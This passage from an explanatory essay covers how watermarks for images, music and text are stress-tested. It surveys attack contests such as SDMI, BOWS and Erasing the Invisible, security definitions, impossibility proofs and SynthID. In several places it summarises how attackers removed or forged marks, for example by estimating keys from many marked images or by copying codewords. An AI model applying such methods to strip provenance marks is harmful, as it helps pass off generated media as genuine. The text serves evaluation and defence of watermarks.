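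In the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a compromise called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that need no manual tuning. The attacks still adapt to each classifier, and an image counts as safe only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

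A standard set of this kind makes results comparable and establishes a minimum level of effort. It cannot show that a defence is secure, but it would catch many weak schemes before experts spend time on them.

Watermark researchers have parts of a standard set of attacks. Gesny and Giboulot ran the same general attacks on the detectors of both neural schemes at a single false positive rate. Lukas and colleagues designed attacks that others could apply to new schemes without inventing a method each time, and recommended testing every future scheme against them. But to make misuse harder, they did not release their code publicly and instead chose to consider requests individually.

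## Public contests to break watermarks

The result of an adaptive study depends on the skill and patience of one research team. A public contest lets many teams attack the same watermark, as outsiders did with the AES candidates. Organisers have held at least four such contests since 2000, one for music and three for images.

### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of about 200 record, electronics and technology companies that wanted music players to recognise and refuse pirated songs. By September 2000 it was considering six technologies, four of them audio watermarks. Its executive director, Leonardo Chiariglione, published an open letter inviting people to break them and offering up to $10,000 for a successful attack.

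Entrants had about three weeks. SDMI gave them no description of the methods or copy of the software. For each watermark, they received one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark, which they had to remove. They could upload attempts to an online detector to learn whether the mark was gone. SDMI expected the music to keep its sound quality but didn't say precisely how much loss was acceptable.

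SDMI's contest received about 450 submissions. Researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, led by Edward Felten, sent in altered songs for all four watermarks, and the online detector accepted them all. SDMI denied that this was a break. It argued that a silent file would also have lost its mark, so the detector's result proved little without a check of the sound quality. The two sides could not use the rules to settle the dispute because SDMI had not defined acceptable quality in advance.

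Entrants who wanted the prize money had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Felten's team refused and planned to present its findings at a workshop in April 2001. An executive of the Recording Industry Association of America then wrote to warn the researchers that they could face legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against circumventing copy protection. They withdrew the paper and in June sued for the right to publish it. The association replied that it had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper that August. A judge dismissed the case in November.

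Cipher competitions depend on published attacks, because other researchers check them, extend them and try them on related designs. SDMI's rules and the letter each gave successful attackers a reason not to publish. In May 2001 the consortium announced that its members could not agree to adopt any of the technologies.

### BOWS and BOWS-2

Academic researchers organised the next two contests. ECRYPT, a European network of cryptography researchers, launched Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS) in December 2005. Entrants received three greyscale pictures and had to make the watermark undetectable while keeping each picture at a PSNR of 30 dB or better. They could test their attempts on an online detector. The entrant who damaged the pictures least would win. The organisers kept the watermarking method secret for three months, then published it and let the contest run for three more.

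A team led by Scott Craver, who had also worked on the SDMI attack, won the first phase with an average of about 39 dB. By the end of the second phase, Andreas Westfeld had reached about 60 dB, a change about one-tenth as large. Publication may have helped, but attackers also had more time and could keep querying the detector.

Ranking entrants by damage made the contest more informative than a pass-or-fail result, which would have shown only that the first watermark was broken. The damage figures also showed how little an attacker needed to change and how quickly that amount shrank. Among watermark tests, this is perhaps the nearest equivalent to tracking how many rounds of a cipher people can break.

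BOWS-2 ran from July 2007 to April 2008. Its organisers, Patrick Bas and Teddy Furon, designed the Broken-Arrows scheme for it. Gesny and Giboulot later compared this scheme with neural watermarks. The contest had three three-month stages, each with a different threat model. The first focused on processing the pictures, the second on querying the detector many times, and the third on what an attacker could learn from 10,000 pictures marked with the same key.

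Entrants removed the mark in every stage, although Bas and Furon had included countermeasures against repeated queries. In 2009 Bas and Westfeld, who had attacked the scheme, reported that they could estimate the key from the 10,000 pictures and then remove the mark at about 42 dB. Gesny and Giboulot did not test this kind of attack. Their attacker worked on single pictures, and Broken-Arrows held up better than the neural schemes under those conditions. Its key gives less protection if the owner uses it on thousands of pictures that an attacker can collect.

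### Erasing the Invisible: the rules

The largest contest took place in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. University of Maryland researchers led it, including several who had built *WAVES*. It featured eight watermarking pipelines, from older basic models to advanced ones, according to *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks*, an article from TRAILS, an AI institute based at the university.

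The organisers ran two tracks. In the black-box track, entrants received marked images and no information about the watermarks. The Erasing the Invisible website compares this to companies keeping their methods confidential. In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming its watermarking method, but entrants did not know the exact settings or which generator had made the images.

Each track had 300 images. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the beige-box images carried a modified StegaStamp watermark and the other half a variant of Tree-Ring. Entrants altered the images on their own computers and uploaded the results for scoring.

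Erasing the Invisible (2024) accepted submissions for 53 days, from 16 September to 7 November, after a practice period of about six weeks. The organisers gave entrants the scoring measures in advance, but warned on the contest's *Getting Started* page that the practice watermarks and images would differ from the real ones.

Entrants had no detector of their own. They could submit up to five times a day and see their scores on a leaderboard, so a team could get at most 265 results in a track. Each result was an average over the whole set of images, so entrants could not tell from it which images had lost their watermarks. The attacker in Gesny and Giboulot's study, by contrast, could ask the detector 2,000 yes-or-no questions about a single photograph.

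The organisers set each detection threshold using 10,000 unmarked images, for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, give the formula for the overall score, in which lower is better:

score = √(A² + Q²)

A is the share of images in which the detector still finds the mark. Q is a damage score that combines eight measures of image quality, including pixel differences, estimates of what a viewer would notice and changes in how attractive the image looks. The contest set no fixed limit on damage, but a team that removed every mark by ruining the images would get a high Q and therefore a poor overall score.

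A formula like this encourages entrants to optimise their score rather than visual quality. The organisers therefore had human judges choose the prizewinners and required leading teams to hand over their methods and code for inspection. They also prohibited exploiting loopholes, such as a leak of the underlying model, and asked entrants to report any they found. This was a reasonable way to keep the contest fair, but a real attacker with a leaked detector would use it.

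### Erasing the Invisible: the results

Ding, An and colleagues (2025), in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, count 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, or about nine per team. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while keeping image quality high. Shamshad and colleagues, whose team came first in both tracks, reproduce the top of the leaderboard:

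| Track | Place | Marks still detected | Damage score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 | 4.3% | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | 2 | 6.3% | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | 3 | 8.7% | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | 1 | 3.7% | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | 2 | 5.0% | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | 3 | 12.7% | 0.222 | 0.256 |

TRAILS agrees about the winner but lists a different team in third place in the black-box track. The human review may account for this.

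These attackers could have reached lower detection rates. The team with the winning beige-box entry gave up a few removals to get better-looking images, because damage contributed far more to its score than surviving marks did. Removing the last 3.7% of the marks without further damage would have improved the score only from 0.157 to 0.153. An earlier version of the attack left 2.3% of the marks detectable, about 7 images instead of 11, but scored worse because it damaged the images more.

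Knowing the watermarking method seems to have helped attackers less than might be expected. The winning team removed nearly the same share of watermarks in both tracks, and the third-placed team in the black-box track removed more than the third-placed team in the beige-box track. But the tracks used different sets of watermarks, so these results do not show how much knowing the method helped by itself. The organisers also offered $5,100 of the $7,000 in prizes for the black-box track, which may have drawn more effort there.

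The black-box track also kept less secret than its name suggests. TRAILS reports that successful teams sorted the images into groups and used different attacks on different groups. Some watermarks leave traces that a careful observer can find, and those traces can be enough to choose an attack without being told the scheme. A company that relies on an undisclosed method should therefore not assume that attackers can learn nothing about it.

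### Comparing the contest with the benchmark

*WAVES* had tested StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the two methods in the beige-box track, at the same false positive rate. The sources that describe the winning entries do not give separate detection rates for the two methods, but the available figures are enough for a comparison.

Serzhenko and colleagues report removing the StegaStamp mark from all 150 images, with a damage score of 0.130. The winning entry left about 11 marks detectable across the whole track. Even if all of them were Tree-Ring marks, the detection rate for Tree-Ring would be at most 11/150, or about 7%.

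| Scheme | Average in *WAVES* | Lowest for any attack in *WAVES* | Best known contest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 89% | 36% | 0% |
| Tree-Ring | 73% | 28% | at most about 7% |

Part of the difference could arise because the benchmark figures are averages over several attack strengths and the contest used altered versions of both schemes on other images. A strong version of one attack in *WAVES* had already reduced Tree-Ring's detection rate to nearly zero, so its failure in the contest was not entirely new.

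StegaStamp is the clearer case. Its lowest figure in *WAVES* came from rotation, which the damage score penalises heavily. During the contest, Shamshad and colleagues tried an adversarial attack modelled on those in *WAVES*, and it failed, as those had. An attack built for StegaStamp succeeded. The *WAVES* team had thought this possible, and contestants confirmed it in less than eight weeks of open competition.

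Serzhenko and colleagues nevertheless finished only fifth, out of 65 participants by their count. Presumably their attack on the other half of the images did much worse. An entrant who does very well against one scheme and poorly against another will look mediocre in a combined ranking, just as a watermark with one fatal weakness can look good in an average. Anyone deciding whether to use StegaStamp needs to know about the best attack on it, which the overall winner's score does not identify.

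The organisers drew much the same lesson. TRAILS reports that the winners used different methods but all tailored their attacks to each watermark. Beige-box teams matched attacks to the named methods. Black-box teams faced a wider range of watermarks, including complex combinations, and first had to work out which images belonged together. Most of the eight pipelines were not robust enough against the top teams.

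The contest provides less evidence about large-scale attacks. Ding, Rabbani and colleagues had announced in *Erasing the Invisible* that teams would develop their attacks on 10,000 images and the organisers would run the final evaluation on 50,000. In the actual contest, teams were scored on the same 300 images they worked on, so they could adjust their attacks to those images. Shamshad and colleagues sorted their black-box images by hand. A forger can do that for one valuable picture, but someone who wants to strip watermarks from millions of images would need to automate the sorting.

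Ding, An and colleagues have released the images, the evaluation software and the results, so other researchers can test new watermarks and attacks against the same baseline.

### Contests for designers

In earlier contests, outsiders attacked watermarks that the organisers or their partners had chosen. Two contests in 2026 instead asked outsiders for new watermarks.

JPEG Trust (2026), an international standards project on trust in digital media, ran an image watermarking contest from February to April, using evaluation criteria from its work on a planned standard for media watermarking. Each entry had to hide 100 random bits in an image. The organisers measured how visibly the image changed, then the share of wrong bits after 19 kinds of processing, including noise, rotation, cropping, five compression formats and editing by generative AI.

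Entrants received the test software at the start, with the settings that the organisers would use, so they could train their watermarks on the test. To limit this, the organisers planned to retest the best entries on unseen images. Retesting would catch a watermark that works only on familiar images, but it would miss one that fails against unfamiliar attacks. The criteria did not include forgery or false positives.

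The rules did require the top three teams to publish their code and submit their trained models. This would let outsiders attack their entries, much as NIST let outsiders attack the AES candidates. But the organisers scheduled the announcement of the winners for 30 April, 15 days after entries closed, and planned no period of public attack before it. A serious weakness found later would come too late to affect the choice of winners.

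The other contest, PAN's *Text Watermarking* (2026), was part of a series of research contests on text forensics. Teams had to submit software that could mark a political speech and later detect the mark. The organisers used each entry to mark their own texts, attacked the marked versions with varying severity and ran the entry's detector on the results.

They scored each entry by multiplying a measure of how close the marked text stayed to the original by the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on marked and unmarked texts. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Five teams entered seven systems. The winner reached 82.4%, and the baseline described earlier, which marks text by favouring certain words, reached 72.0%.

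If the winner's errors were evenly divided between marked and unmarked texts, it would wrongly flag about 18% of unmarked ones. That error rate would make the system unusable on a large website, and it shows how much harder it is to mark a finished speech than an image, which has many more details that a program can change unnoticed. The sixth-placed system had almost the same accuracy, at 81.9%, but altered the texts more.

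Neither contest let outsiders attack the entries. No public contest in 2025 or 2026 appears to have invited new watermark designs and then let everyone try to break them, as cipher competitions do.

### How the formats differ from a cipher competition

The AES competition took 26 months from accepting candidates to choosing a winner. The table compares it with the watermark contests.

| Contest | Who supplied the designs | Who attacked them | What attackers had | Time to attack |
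|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Any team | Anyone, including rival designers | Full designs and software | 26 months |
| SDMI | Companies, for a consortium | Anyone | Music clips, online detector | 3 weeks |
| BOWS | Organisers | Anyone | Three pictures, online detector, later the method | 6 months |
| BOWS-2 | Organisers | Anyone | Pictures, online detector, later 10,000 marked pictures | 9 months |
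| Erasing the Invisible | Organisers | Anyone | 300 images per track, leaderboard scores, names of methods in one track | 53 days |
| JPEG Trust | Any team | Organisers, from a fixed list | Not applicable | None |
| PAN | Any team | Organisers | Not applicable | None |

The attackers had much less information than they would have had under Kerckhoffs's principle. Only BOWS is known to have published its method partway through the contest as a planned step. Entrants in the beige-box track knew the names of two published methods and could study public copies of similar systems, but they could not study the exact detectors they had to defeat. The attackers succeeded anyway, and their limited information makes the results more damaging to the watermarks.

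In a cipher competition, designers who attack a rival's entry also improve their own chances of winning. None of the four attack contests asked entrants for rival designs, and entrants in the two design contests could not gain by finding flaws in each other's work. Prize money is a weak substitute for the incentive to beat a rival. Bruce Schneier argued in his 1998 essay *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* that cipher-breaking prizes rarely pay for the time an expert would need. The first prize in the beige-box track was $1,200.

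Attackers also submitted different things to the two contests. NIST received 28 papers in the first round of the AES competition. A paper explains a weakness, and other people can build on it in the next round. Erasing the Invisible received 2,722 submissions, each a folder of altered images, and many were probably small adjustments to the team's previous attempt. The organisers encouraged general discussion but did not let teams share code or submissions with each other until the contest was over.

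These contests also did not eliminate designs that were broken, as the AES competition did with its weakest candidates. Erasing the Invisible ranked attackers and did not select a watermark, so it had no second round to examine the two or three best schemes more closely. SDMI intended to choose a technology, but its members ended the process without choosing one.

All four attack contests also tested only the removal of marks. Entrants never had to put a mark on a picture or song that should not have one, so the contests provide no evidence about forgery, even for the schemes they tested most thoroughly.

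### What it means if nobody wins

One successful attack proves that a watermark can fail under the contest's conditions, and more entrants or a longer deadline could not reverse that result. However, the strength of the proof depends on how well the contest defines success, as the argument over sound quality in the SDMI contest showed.

An unsuccessful contest is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how many weaknesses the contestants would be able to find. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 watermarks have a weakness that a capable attacker could exploit. If contestants find 20% of these weaknesses, they eliminate 100 watermarks, and 400 of the remaining 900 (44%, down from 50%) are still weak. If they find 90%, only 50 of the remaining 550 (9%) are weak.

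Outsiders cannot tell from the number of entries which kind of contest they are looking at. Like the AES record, contest leaderboards do not show how much effort went into attacking each scheme, but entrants can supply some of that information afterwards. Shamshad and colleagues, for instance, describe several failed attacks that left the watermarks in place or spoiled the images. If every leading team did the same for each watermark separately, organisers could distinguish schemes that had resisted serious attacks from those that entrants had mostly ignored.

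## What theory says about carrying the cipher method over to watermarks

A successful attack shows that one watermark failed, but not whether a better design would have survived or whether any design could. Cryptographers use definitions and proofs to approach such questions, and some watermark researchers have tried to do the same.

### Defining security by what leaks

Kalker's *Considerations on watermarking security* (2001) proposed a definition of watermark security that researchers still use. Kalker treated a robust watermark as a communication channel hidden in the content, whose capacity falls gradually as the content is damaged. The watermark is secure if unauthorised people cannot access that channel, meaning they cannot remove, detect, estimate, write or change the hidden bits, regardless of what the bits mean.

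Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part I*, count an attack as a security matter only if it goes beyond ordinary processing such as compression. They point out that the attacker's intention is not enough to separate security from robustness. Compressing an image still tests robustness, even when someone does it specifically to remove the mark.

One measure of watermark security comes from Claude Shannon's work on ciphers. An owner chooses a secret key and marks many items with it. The attacker knows the method but not the key, and collects marked items, each of which may reveal a little about the key. The security level is the number of marked items the attacker needs to work out the key or estimate it well enough.

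Cayre and colleagues apply this to a simple scheme that turns each item into a string of bits and overwrites some of them with the message. The key is the ordered list of positions to overwrite. With 512 bits and 64 secret positions, there are about 2^570 possible keys, far more than AES has. How much protection they give depends on what the attacker sees:

- **Only marked items.** If the messages are random, the attacker learns nothing about the key from any number of items. If the message is always the same, the secret positions stand out because their bits never change.
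- **Marked items and their messages.** The attacker can rule out every position whose bit disagrees with the message. After N items, the expected number of candidates for each secret position is 1 + 511/2^N. That is about 17 after five items, 2 after nine and 1.02 after fifteen.
- **Marked items and their originals.** Each pair reveals on average half of the positions still unknown, so the attacker has about 63 of the 64 after six pairs. But the order remains unknown, so the attacker can erase messages without being able to read or write them.

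The huge number of keys therefore gives little protection against an attacker who knows some of the messages.

Spread-spectrum watermarks, a classic type, add a faint pattern built from secret signals called carriers. For an attacker who knows the messages, Cayre and colleagues derive this security level:

N* = C × (power of the content / power of the mark)

C is the number of carriers. With 64 carriers and content 100 times as powerful as the mark, N* is 6,400 items. Doubling the mark's power halves N* to 3,200. In this model, the extra strength that helps a mark survive damage also makes its key leak faster.

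### The security ratio

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, express a similar idea as a ratio. Their detector converts each image into L numbers, and a secret key determines how the message is spread among them. The security ratio is

η = N / L

N is the smallest number of marked images that an attacker who estimates the key by a particular method needs to forge a chosen codeword more often than by pure guessing. A codeword is the message with extra bits added for error correction. The attacker needs about 1,000 marked images if L is 512 and η is 2, but no number is enough if η is infinite.

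The method they consider looks for directions in which marked images vary more or less than unmarked ones. For their own scheme, SSB, they obtain

η = [(1 − s√α) / (1 − s)]²

Here α is the length of the codeword divided by L, and s is the spread of the marked values, on a scale where unmarked values have a spread of 1. In one of their examples, L = 512, the codeword is 256 bits long and s ≈ 0.60, which gives η ≈ 2.1, or about 1,070 images. As s approaches 1, marked and unmarked values become equally spread out and η grows without limit.

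SSB can be set to reach that point. The setting also affects how much noise the message can withstand and how closely the marked images match the generator's usual output, so designers have to balance all three.

Even an infinite ratio covers only one method of estimating the key, and someone may find a better one. Likewise, a proof that a cipher resists one known type of attack is useful but does not show that the cipher is secure.

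### The key and the network need separate tests

Gesny and Giboulot divide a watermark detector into two parts in their paper on SNW, the scheme that adds a key to PixelSeal's network design. A neural network first converts the image into numbers, then a keyed step reads the codeword from them. Gesny and Giboulot use "watermarking security" for the keyed step and "adversarial robustness" for the network's resistance to small, calculated changes in the image.

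An attacker who estimates the key can write any message into any image, while one who fools the network gets a change that works on one image but may not work on other images or systems. Repeating the attack on the network can still cause a lot of harm, but each success may need new work.

The proof that SNW has an infinite security ratio against the method described above does not cover its network, which an attacker can still try to mislead with small changes. Gesny and Giboulot leave that problem to research on adversarial examples. They criticise Google's SynthID report for mixing the two problems, but also say it is the only paper of its kind they know that discusses watermark security.

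Schemes without a key have no security by this definition. Suppose a company publishes everything except the last layer of its decoder. Gesny and Giboulot show that an attacker could calculate this layer from L + 1 images marked with known messages, where L is how many numbers the network outputs. SNW's network outputs 768, so 769 images would be enough.

Adding a key doesn't have to make the message shorter. SNW carries up to 656 bits, compared with 256 for PixelSeal, which has almost the same network. But if a message uses only some of the available dimensions, the designer has to put part of the mark's strength into random noise to hide which dimensions carry the message.

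### What the impossibility results assume

Several proofs set limits on how well any watermark can resist removal. They rest on different assumptions, and none shows that every watermark is useless.

*Watermarks in the Sand*, first published by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues in 2023, gives the most general proof. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, summarises it. The proof assumes that the attacker has one tool that judges whether an output is still good enough and another that makes small edits without spoiling it. The attacker edits the output repeatedly and keeps only the acceptable results. A detector with a low false positive rate can label only a small share of all acceptable outputs as marked, so a long enough random walk among them should end at an unmarked one.

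The attacker does not need to know the watermarking method or its key, so a better key would not help. However, the proof does not establish how many edits a particular watermark would withstand. The tools for the attack may also be hard to obtain. Someone who wants to pass off one generated photograph as genuine can judge the result by eye, but removing marks from a million pictures requires a reliable automatic way to judge the results.

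A second proof, published in 2024 by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues, shows that regeneration attacks can remove pixel-level marks, which change a finished picture too slightly for anyone to see. It does not settle whether regeneration can remove more visible marks or those planted in a generator's starting noise. The proof is consistent with StegaStamp's high survival rate under regeneration in *WAVES*, since StegaStamp changes pictures more visibly than most schemes do.

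Francati and colleagues prove a third limit, which gives an exact number. They treat a mark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q, and an attacker as someone who changes each symbol independently of the others. The detector may use a secret key and even the prompt that produced the content. They show that no detector can both keep its false positives low and reliably find the mark once the attacker can change more than this share of the symbols:

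1 − 1/q

For bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half. To see why the limit holds, suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one, producing a completely random string. By chance, about one symbol in q stays the same, so the share that changes is about 1 − 1/q. The detector cannot both classify this string as marked, which robustness requires, and classify random strings as unmarked, which it must do to avoid false positives.

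Accepting more false positives hardly helps, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of random strings will still miss about 99% of marks an attacker has scrambled in this way.

Below the limit, detection is possible in principle. Francati and colleagues prove this with a simple code in which the secret key is itself the mark and the detector counts matching symbols. If the mark has 10,000 bits and an attacker flips 45% of them, about 5,500 still match. An unmarked string would have about 5,000 matches, give or take 50, so the mark is easy to detect.

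Carrying a message is harder than being detected. In their paper on diffusion models, Gesny and Giboulot use Shannon's formula for the number of message bits that each bit of the codeword can carry when a share p of the bits is wrong:

capacity = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Share of wrong bits | Capacity per bit | Codeword bits needed for a 100-bit message |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 189 |
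| 20% | 0.278 | 360 |
| 45% | 0.007 | about 13,800 |
| 50% | 0 | impossible |

These limits are measured in wrong bits, while users care about damage to the picture. If attackers had to ruin a picture to flip half of the bits, the coding limit would not weaken the watermark. The proof does not show how much visible damage flipping that many bits requires, which is the important question.

Francati and colleagues tested an image watermark by Sam Gunn, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song that stores 16,384 bits in a generator's starting noise. The mark survived added noise, blur and colour changes, which made at most 26% of the bits wrong, and heavy JPEG compression, which made 32% wrong. But slightly cropping and then resizing the images brought the error rate close to 50% in more than 1,000 tests. The decoder failed every time, although the pictures looked almost unchanged.

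In the example described in detail, 48.07% of the bits were wrong. That is still about 316 more correct bits than chance would give, or nearly five standard deviations. If the errors were independent, a detector that knew the codeword could have found this mark. The decoder had to recover an unknown codeword, so it failed before reaching the theoretical limit.

### Watermarks built on cryptography

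The scheme by Gunn and colleagues uses a pseudorandom code, a type of error-correcting code that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. Its codewords look random without the key, but anyone who has the key can recognise them even after some bits have changed. To mark a picture, the software uses the codeword's bits to set the signs of the numbers in the starting noise. The noise still looks ordinary, so the mark should not reduce image quality.

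Outsiders provably cannot distinguish these codes' codewords from random strings efficiently, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The key holder can provably recognise a codeword after independent errors in just under half of its bits, and Francati and colleagues showed that this is the best possible rate. This second guarantee does not cover every image edit, because an edit can change many bits in a coordinated way.

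Gesny and Giboulot argue that such a code can be cryptographically secure while the watermark is not. They imagine a company that marks pictures with one long-lived key and gives each customer a different hidden identity. An attacker knows everything about the system except the key and has one picture made by another customer. The attacker can extract that customer's codeword, still encrypted, and reuse it in a new picture. The detector would then attribute the new picture to that customer.

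An attacker needs only one picture and doesn't have to decrypt anything, so the security ratio is 1/L, the lowest possible value. The same applies to Gaussian Shading, which also encrypts its message. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that the codeword's location must be secret too, as it is in SSB.

This does not contradict the proofs about pseudorandom codes, which concern whether outsiders can detect a mark and whether it survives errors. It also assumes the attacker can estimate the starting noise from a finished picture, which is harder if the company keeps its generator private. But a system that relies on that privacy violates Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires security to depend on the key alone.

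*Watermarking Is Not Cryptography* (Cox, Doërr and Furon, 2006) recommended keeping encryption and watermarking as separate layers. It said that encrypting a hidden message prevents unauthorised people from reading or writing it but does not stop them from removing it. However, an attacker who cannot write a new encrypted message can still copy the codeword of an existing one and reuse it.

Cox and colleagues also describe defending against copying by hiding a digital signature calculated from the content. A signature copied to a new picture would not match it. But an ordinary signature also stops matching after a harmless edit. A more tolerant version has to ignore edits that leave the picture essentially the same, and they consider it very hard to define which edits those are.

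### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

The definition of a successful removal is also vague. For ciphers the definition is exact, since an attack counts as a break if it is faster than brute force. An attack on a watermark succeeds if it removes the mark and leaves the content acceptable, which depends on the viewer and the purpose. A blurred photograph may be useless for an advertisement but still good enough to spread a rumour.

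Hopper, Molnar and Wagner complained long ago, in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, that people had proposed and broken many watermarking schemes while paying little attention to formal security goals. They offered a definition based on computational complexity. Van der Veen, Lemma and colleagues went further in *Security Issues in Digital Audio Watermarking*, calling watermark security fundamentally different from cryptographic security.

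Forgery is easier to define because the detector either accepts a message that the key holder never embedded in the picture or does not. The attacker may also have to keep the picture looking good, but the dispute over how much damage is acceptable matters less.

Keys are another difference. Cao and colleagues allow for keyless schemes in their general definition of a watermarking system, whereas a cipher without a key would make no sense. Even when a watermark has a key, the attacker may not need all of it. Cox and colleagues consider a spread-spectrum mark whose secret carrier is a sequence of n values, each either +1 or −1. An attacker who gets about 70% of them right can remove the mark while keeping good image quality. The chance that a random guess is this close is roughly

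2^(−0.12n)

For n = 256, an attacker would need about 1.8 billion guesses, compared with 2^256 for a 256-bit cipher key. Matching the 2^128 guesses of a 128-bit cipher key would take a carrier of about 1,070 values. An image has room for that, so a longer carrier can make up for the smaller exponent. The more serious problem is that attackers rarely have to guess, because they can get information from marked images and detector answers.

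The next table compares several attacks, using figures from Cox and colleagues and from Cayre and colleagues. For watermarks, n is the number of values or bits the scheme extracts from each item.

| System | Attack | Approximate cost | Effect of doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher with an n-bit key | Trying every key | 2^n trials | Squares the cost |
| Spread-spectrum watermark | Guessing the carrier | 2^(0.12n) guesses | Squares the cost |
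| Spread-spectrum watermark | Querying the detector | n queries | Doubles the cost |
| Known schemes with different keys for marking and detecting | Querying the detector | n² queries | Quadruples the cost |
| Bit-substitution watermark | Comparing marked items with known messages | log₂ n items | Adds one item |

A cipher designer can make brute force infeasible by adding a few dozen bits to the key, but a larger n gives a watermark designer little extra protection against the last three attacks in the table. The figures are for older, hand-designed schemes, but neural detectors don't appear to do better, since attackers have removed their watermarks with a few thousand queries.

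Publishing the detector can also help attackers remove the mark, yet many uses of watermarks would benefit from a detector that anyone can run. Public-key cryptography suggests an obvious approach, which is to use one key for marking and another for detecting. Cox and colleagues report that known schemes of this type failed because the detection key let attackers remove the mark with little visible damage. In 2006 they knew of no practical method that worked and no proof that one could exist.

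If the assumptions of *Watermarks in the Sand* hold, there may be no setting at which a watermark is safe from removal. However, none of the three impossibility results rules out a watermark that resists forgery. The cipher method therefore carries over better to forgery than to removal, since a scheme for resisting forgery can have an exact goal and a key that matters.

### Can a watermark have a security margin?

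A watermark has no rounds to count, but testers could compare the damage that users will accept with the damage that the best known attack causes. With PSNR as the measure, where a higher number means less damage, the margin in decibels would be

margin = lowest acceptable PSNR − PSNR after the best known attack

Suppose that users accept pictures down to 35 dB. Based on the figures in the Broken-Arrows comparison, all three schemes then have a margin of at least 5 dB against ordinary processing (30 dB). Against attackers with full access, the margin is about −5 dB for Broken-Arrows (40 dB) and −25 dB for the neural marks (60 dB). These attackers break all three schemes, but the neural marks are much further from being safe than Broken-Arrows.

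The result is only as reliable as the damage measure. PSNR exaggerates the damage from rotation, so it would greatly overstate the margin for rotation attacks. Testers would need to agree on a better measure, and on a limit on damage, before the attacks begin.

For a keyed scheme, another margin compares the number of marked images an attacker needs with the number available. In the example with η ≈ 2.1, the key starts to leak after about 1,070 images. A company that published a million images under one key would give an attacker more than 900 times that many. It could change keys more often, but Gesny and Giboulot point out that whoever runs the detector would then not know which key to use for a picture of unknown origin.

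Organisers could also copy the practice of attacking weakened ciphers first. They could start by giving attackers a generous limit on image damage, many marked images and unlimited detector queries, then tighten the conditions each time attackers succeed. If attackers made progress under the easy conditions, users would have a warning before the full scheme fails.

Restoring a lost security margin would be harder for a watermark than for a cipher, where adding rounds mainly makes it slower. A stronger watermark damages the picture more, and in the spread-spectrum model it also lets an attacker learn the key sooner.

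### Would a competition be useful if every entry failed?

If a determined attacker can always remove a watermark, a competition to find an unremovable one might have no winner. It would take up scarce experts' time and could leave behind working attacks.

One reply is that the purpose of an open competition is to find out whether watermarks are reliable. Governments and companies need to know this before they build laws and products around them. The theory does not settle the question, because it does not establish whether an attacker would need a minute or a year to defeat a given scheme. If every entry failed quickly, that would be strong evidence against relying on any available watermark, provided the entries included the best designs.

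This reply works only if the organisers are willing to announce that nobody won. If they had to produce a standard by a fixed date, they would tend to choose the least bad entry, and buyers might take that choice as proof of security.

The other reply is to set a weaker goal, such as making removal difficult. Organisers could measure how much computing time, how many queries and how much visible damage each attack needs, and rank the designs accordingly. At five minutes of computing per image, the upper figure reported for the method by Kassis and Hengartner, removing the marks from a million images would take about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years on one machine. That might discourage someone who wants to flood a website with unmarked pictures, but it would not discourage someone with a single fake photograph to spread before an election.

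The effort needed for an attack can also fall suddenly. The first attacker may spend months finding a method, but anyone who gets the resulting software needs only the computing time to run it, and a faster version may follow. A measurement of this effort is therefore valid only for the date of the test and the attacks known then. Cipher users face the same uncertainty about future attacks, but breaking a cipher by brute force takes far more computation than any computer can do, while an attack on a watermark may already take only five minutes.

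## How deployed watermarks are tested, and what the rules require

Companies already use watermarks widely, while researchers are still working out how to test them. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content carry its SynthID watermarks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). A year earlier, it had counted just over ten billion images and video frames.

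OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao also use SynthID, and Apple is to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A weakness in SynthID could therefore affect several companies at once, though they may use different versions.

### What Google has published about SynthID

Gowal and colleagues describe how the image watermark works and what they trained it to do, but Google has kept the trained networks private. One part of the detector decides whether a mark is present, and another reads the message.

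For the first decision, they favour comparing an image's detector score with the scores of n unmarked images that the company has set aside:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector reports a mark if p is small enough. If none of 9,999 unmarked images scores as high as the new one, p is 1/10,000. Getting p down to one in a million takes at least 999,999 unmarked images. This method avoids the coin-toss assumption, but its guarantee covers only images similar to the ones set aside, not an image that a forger has designed to score highly.

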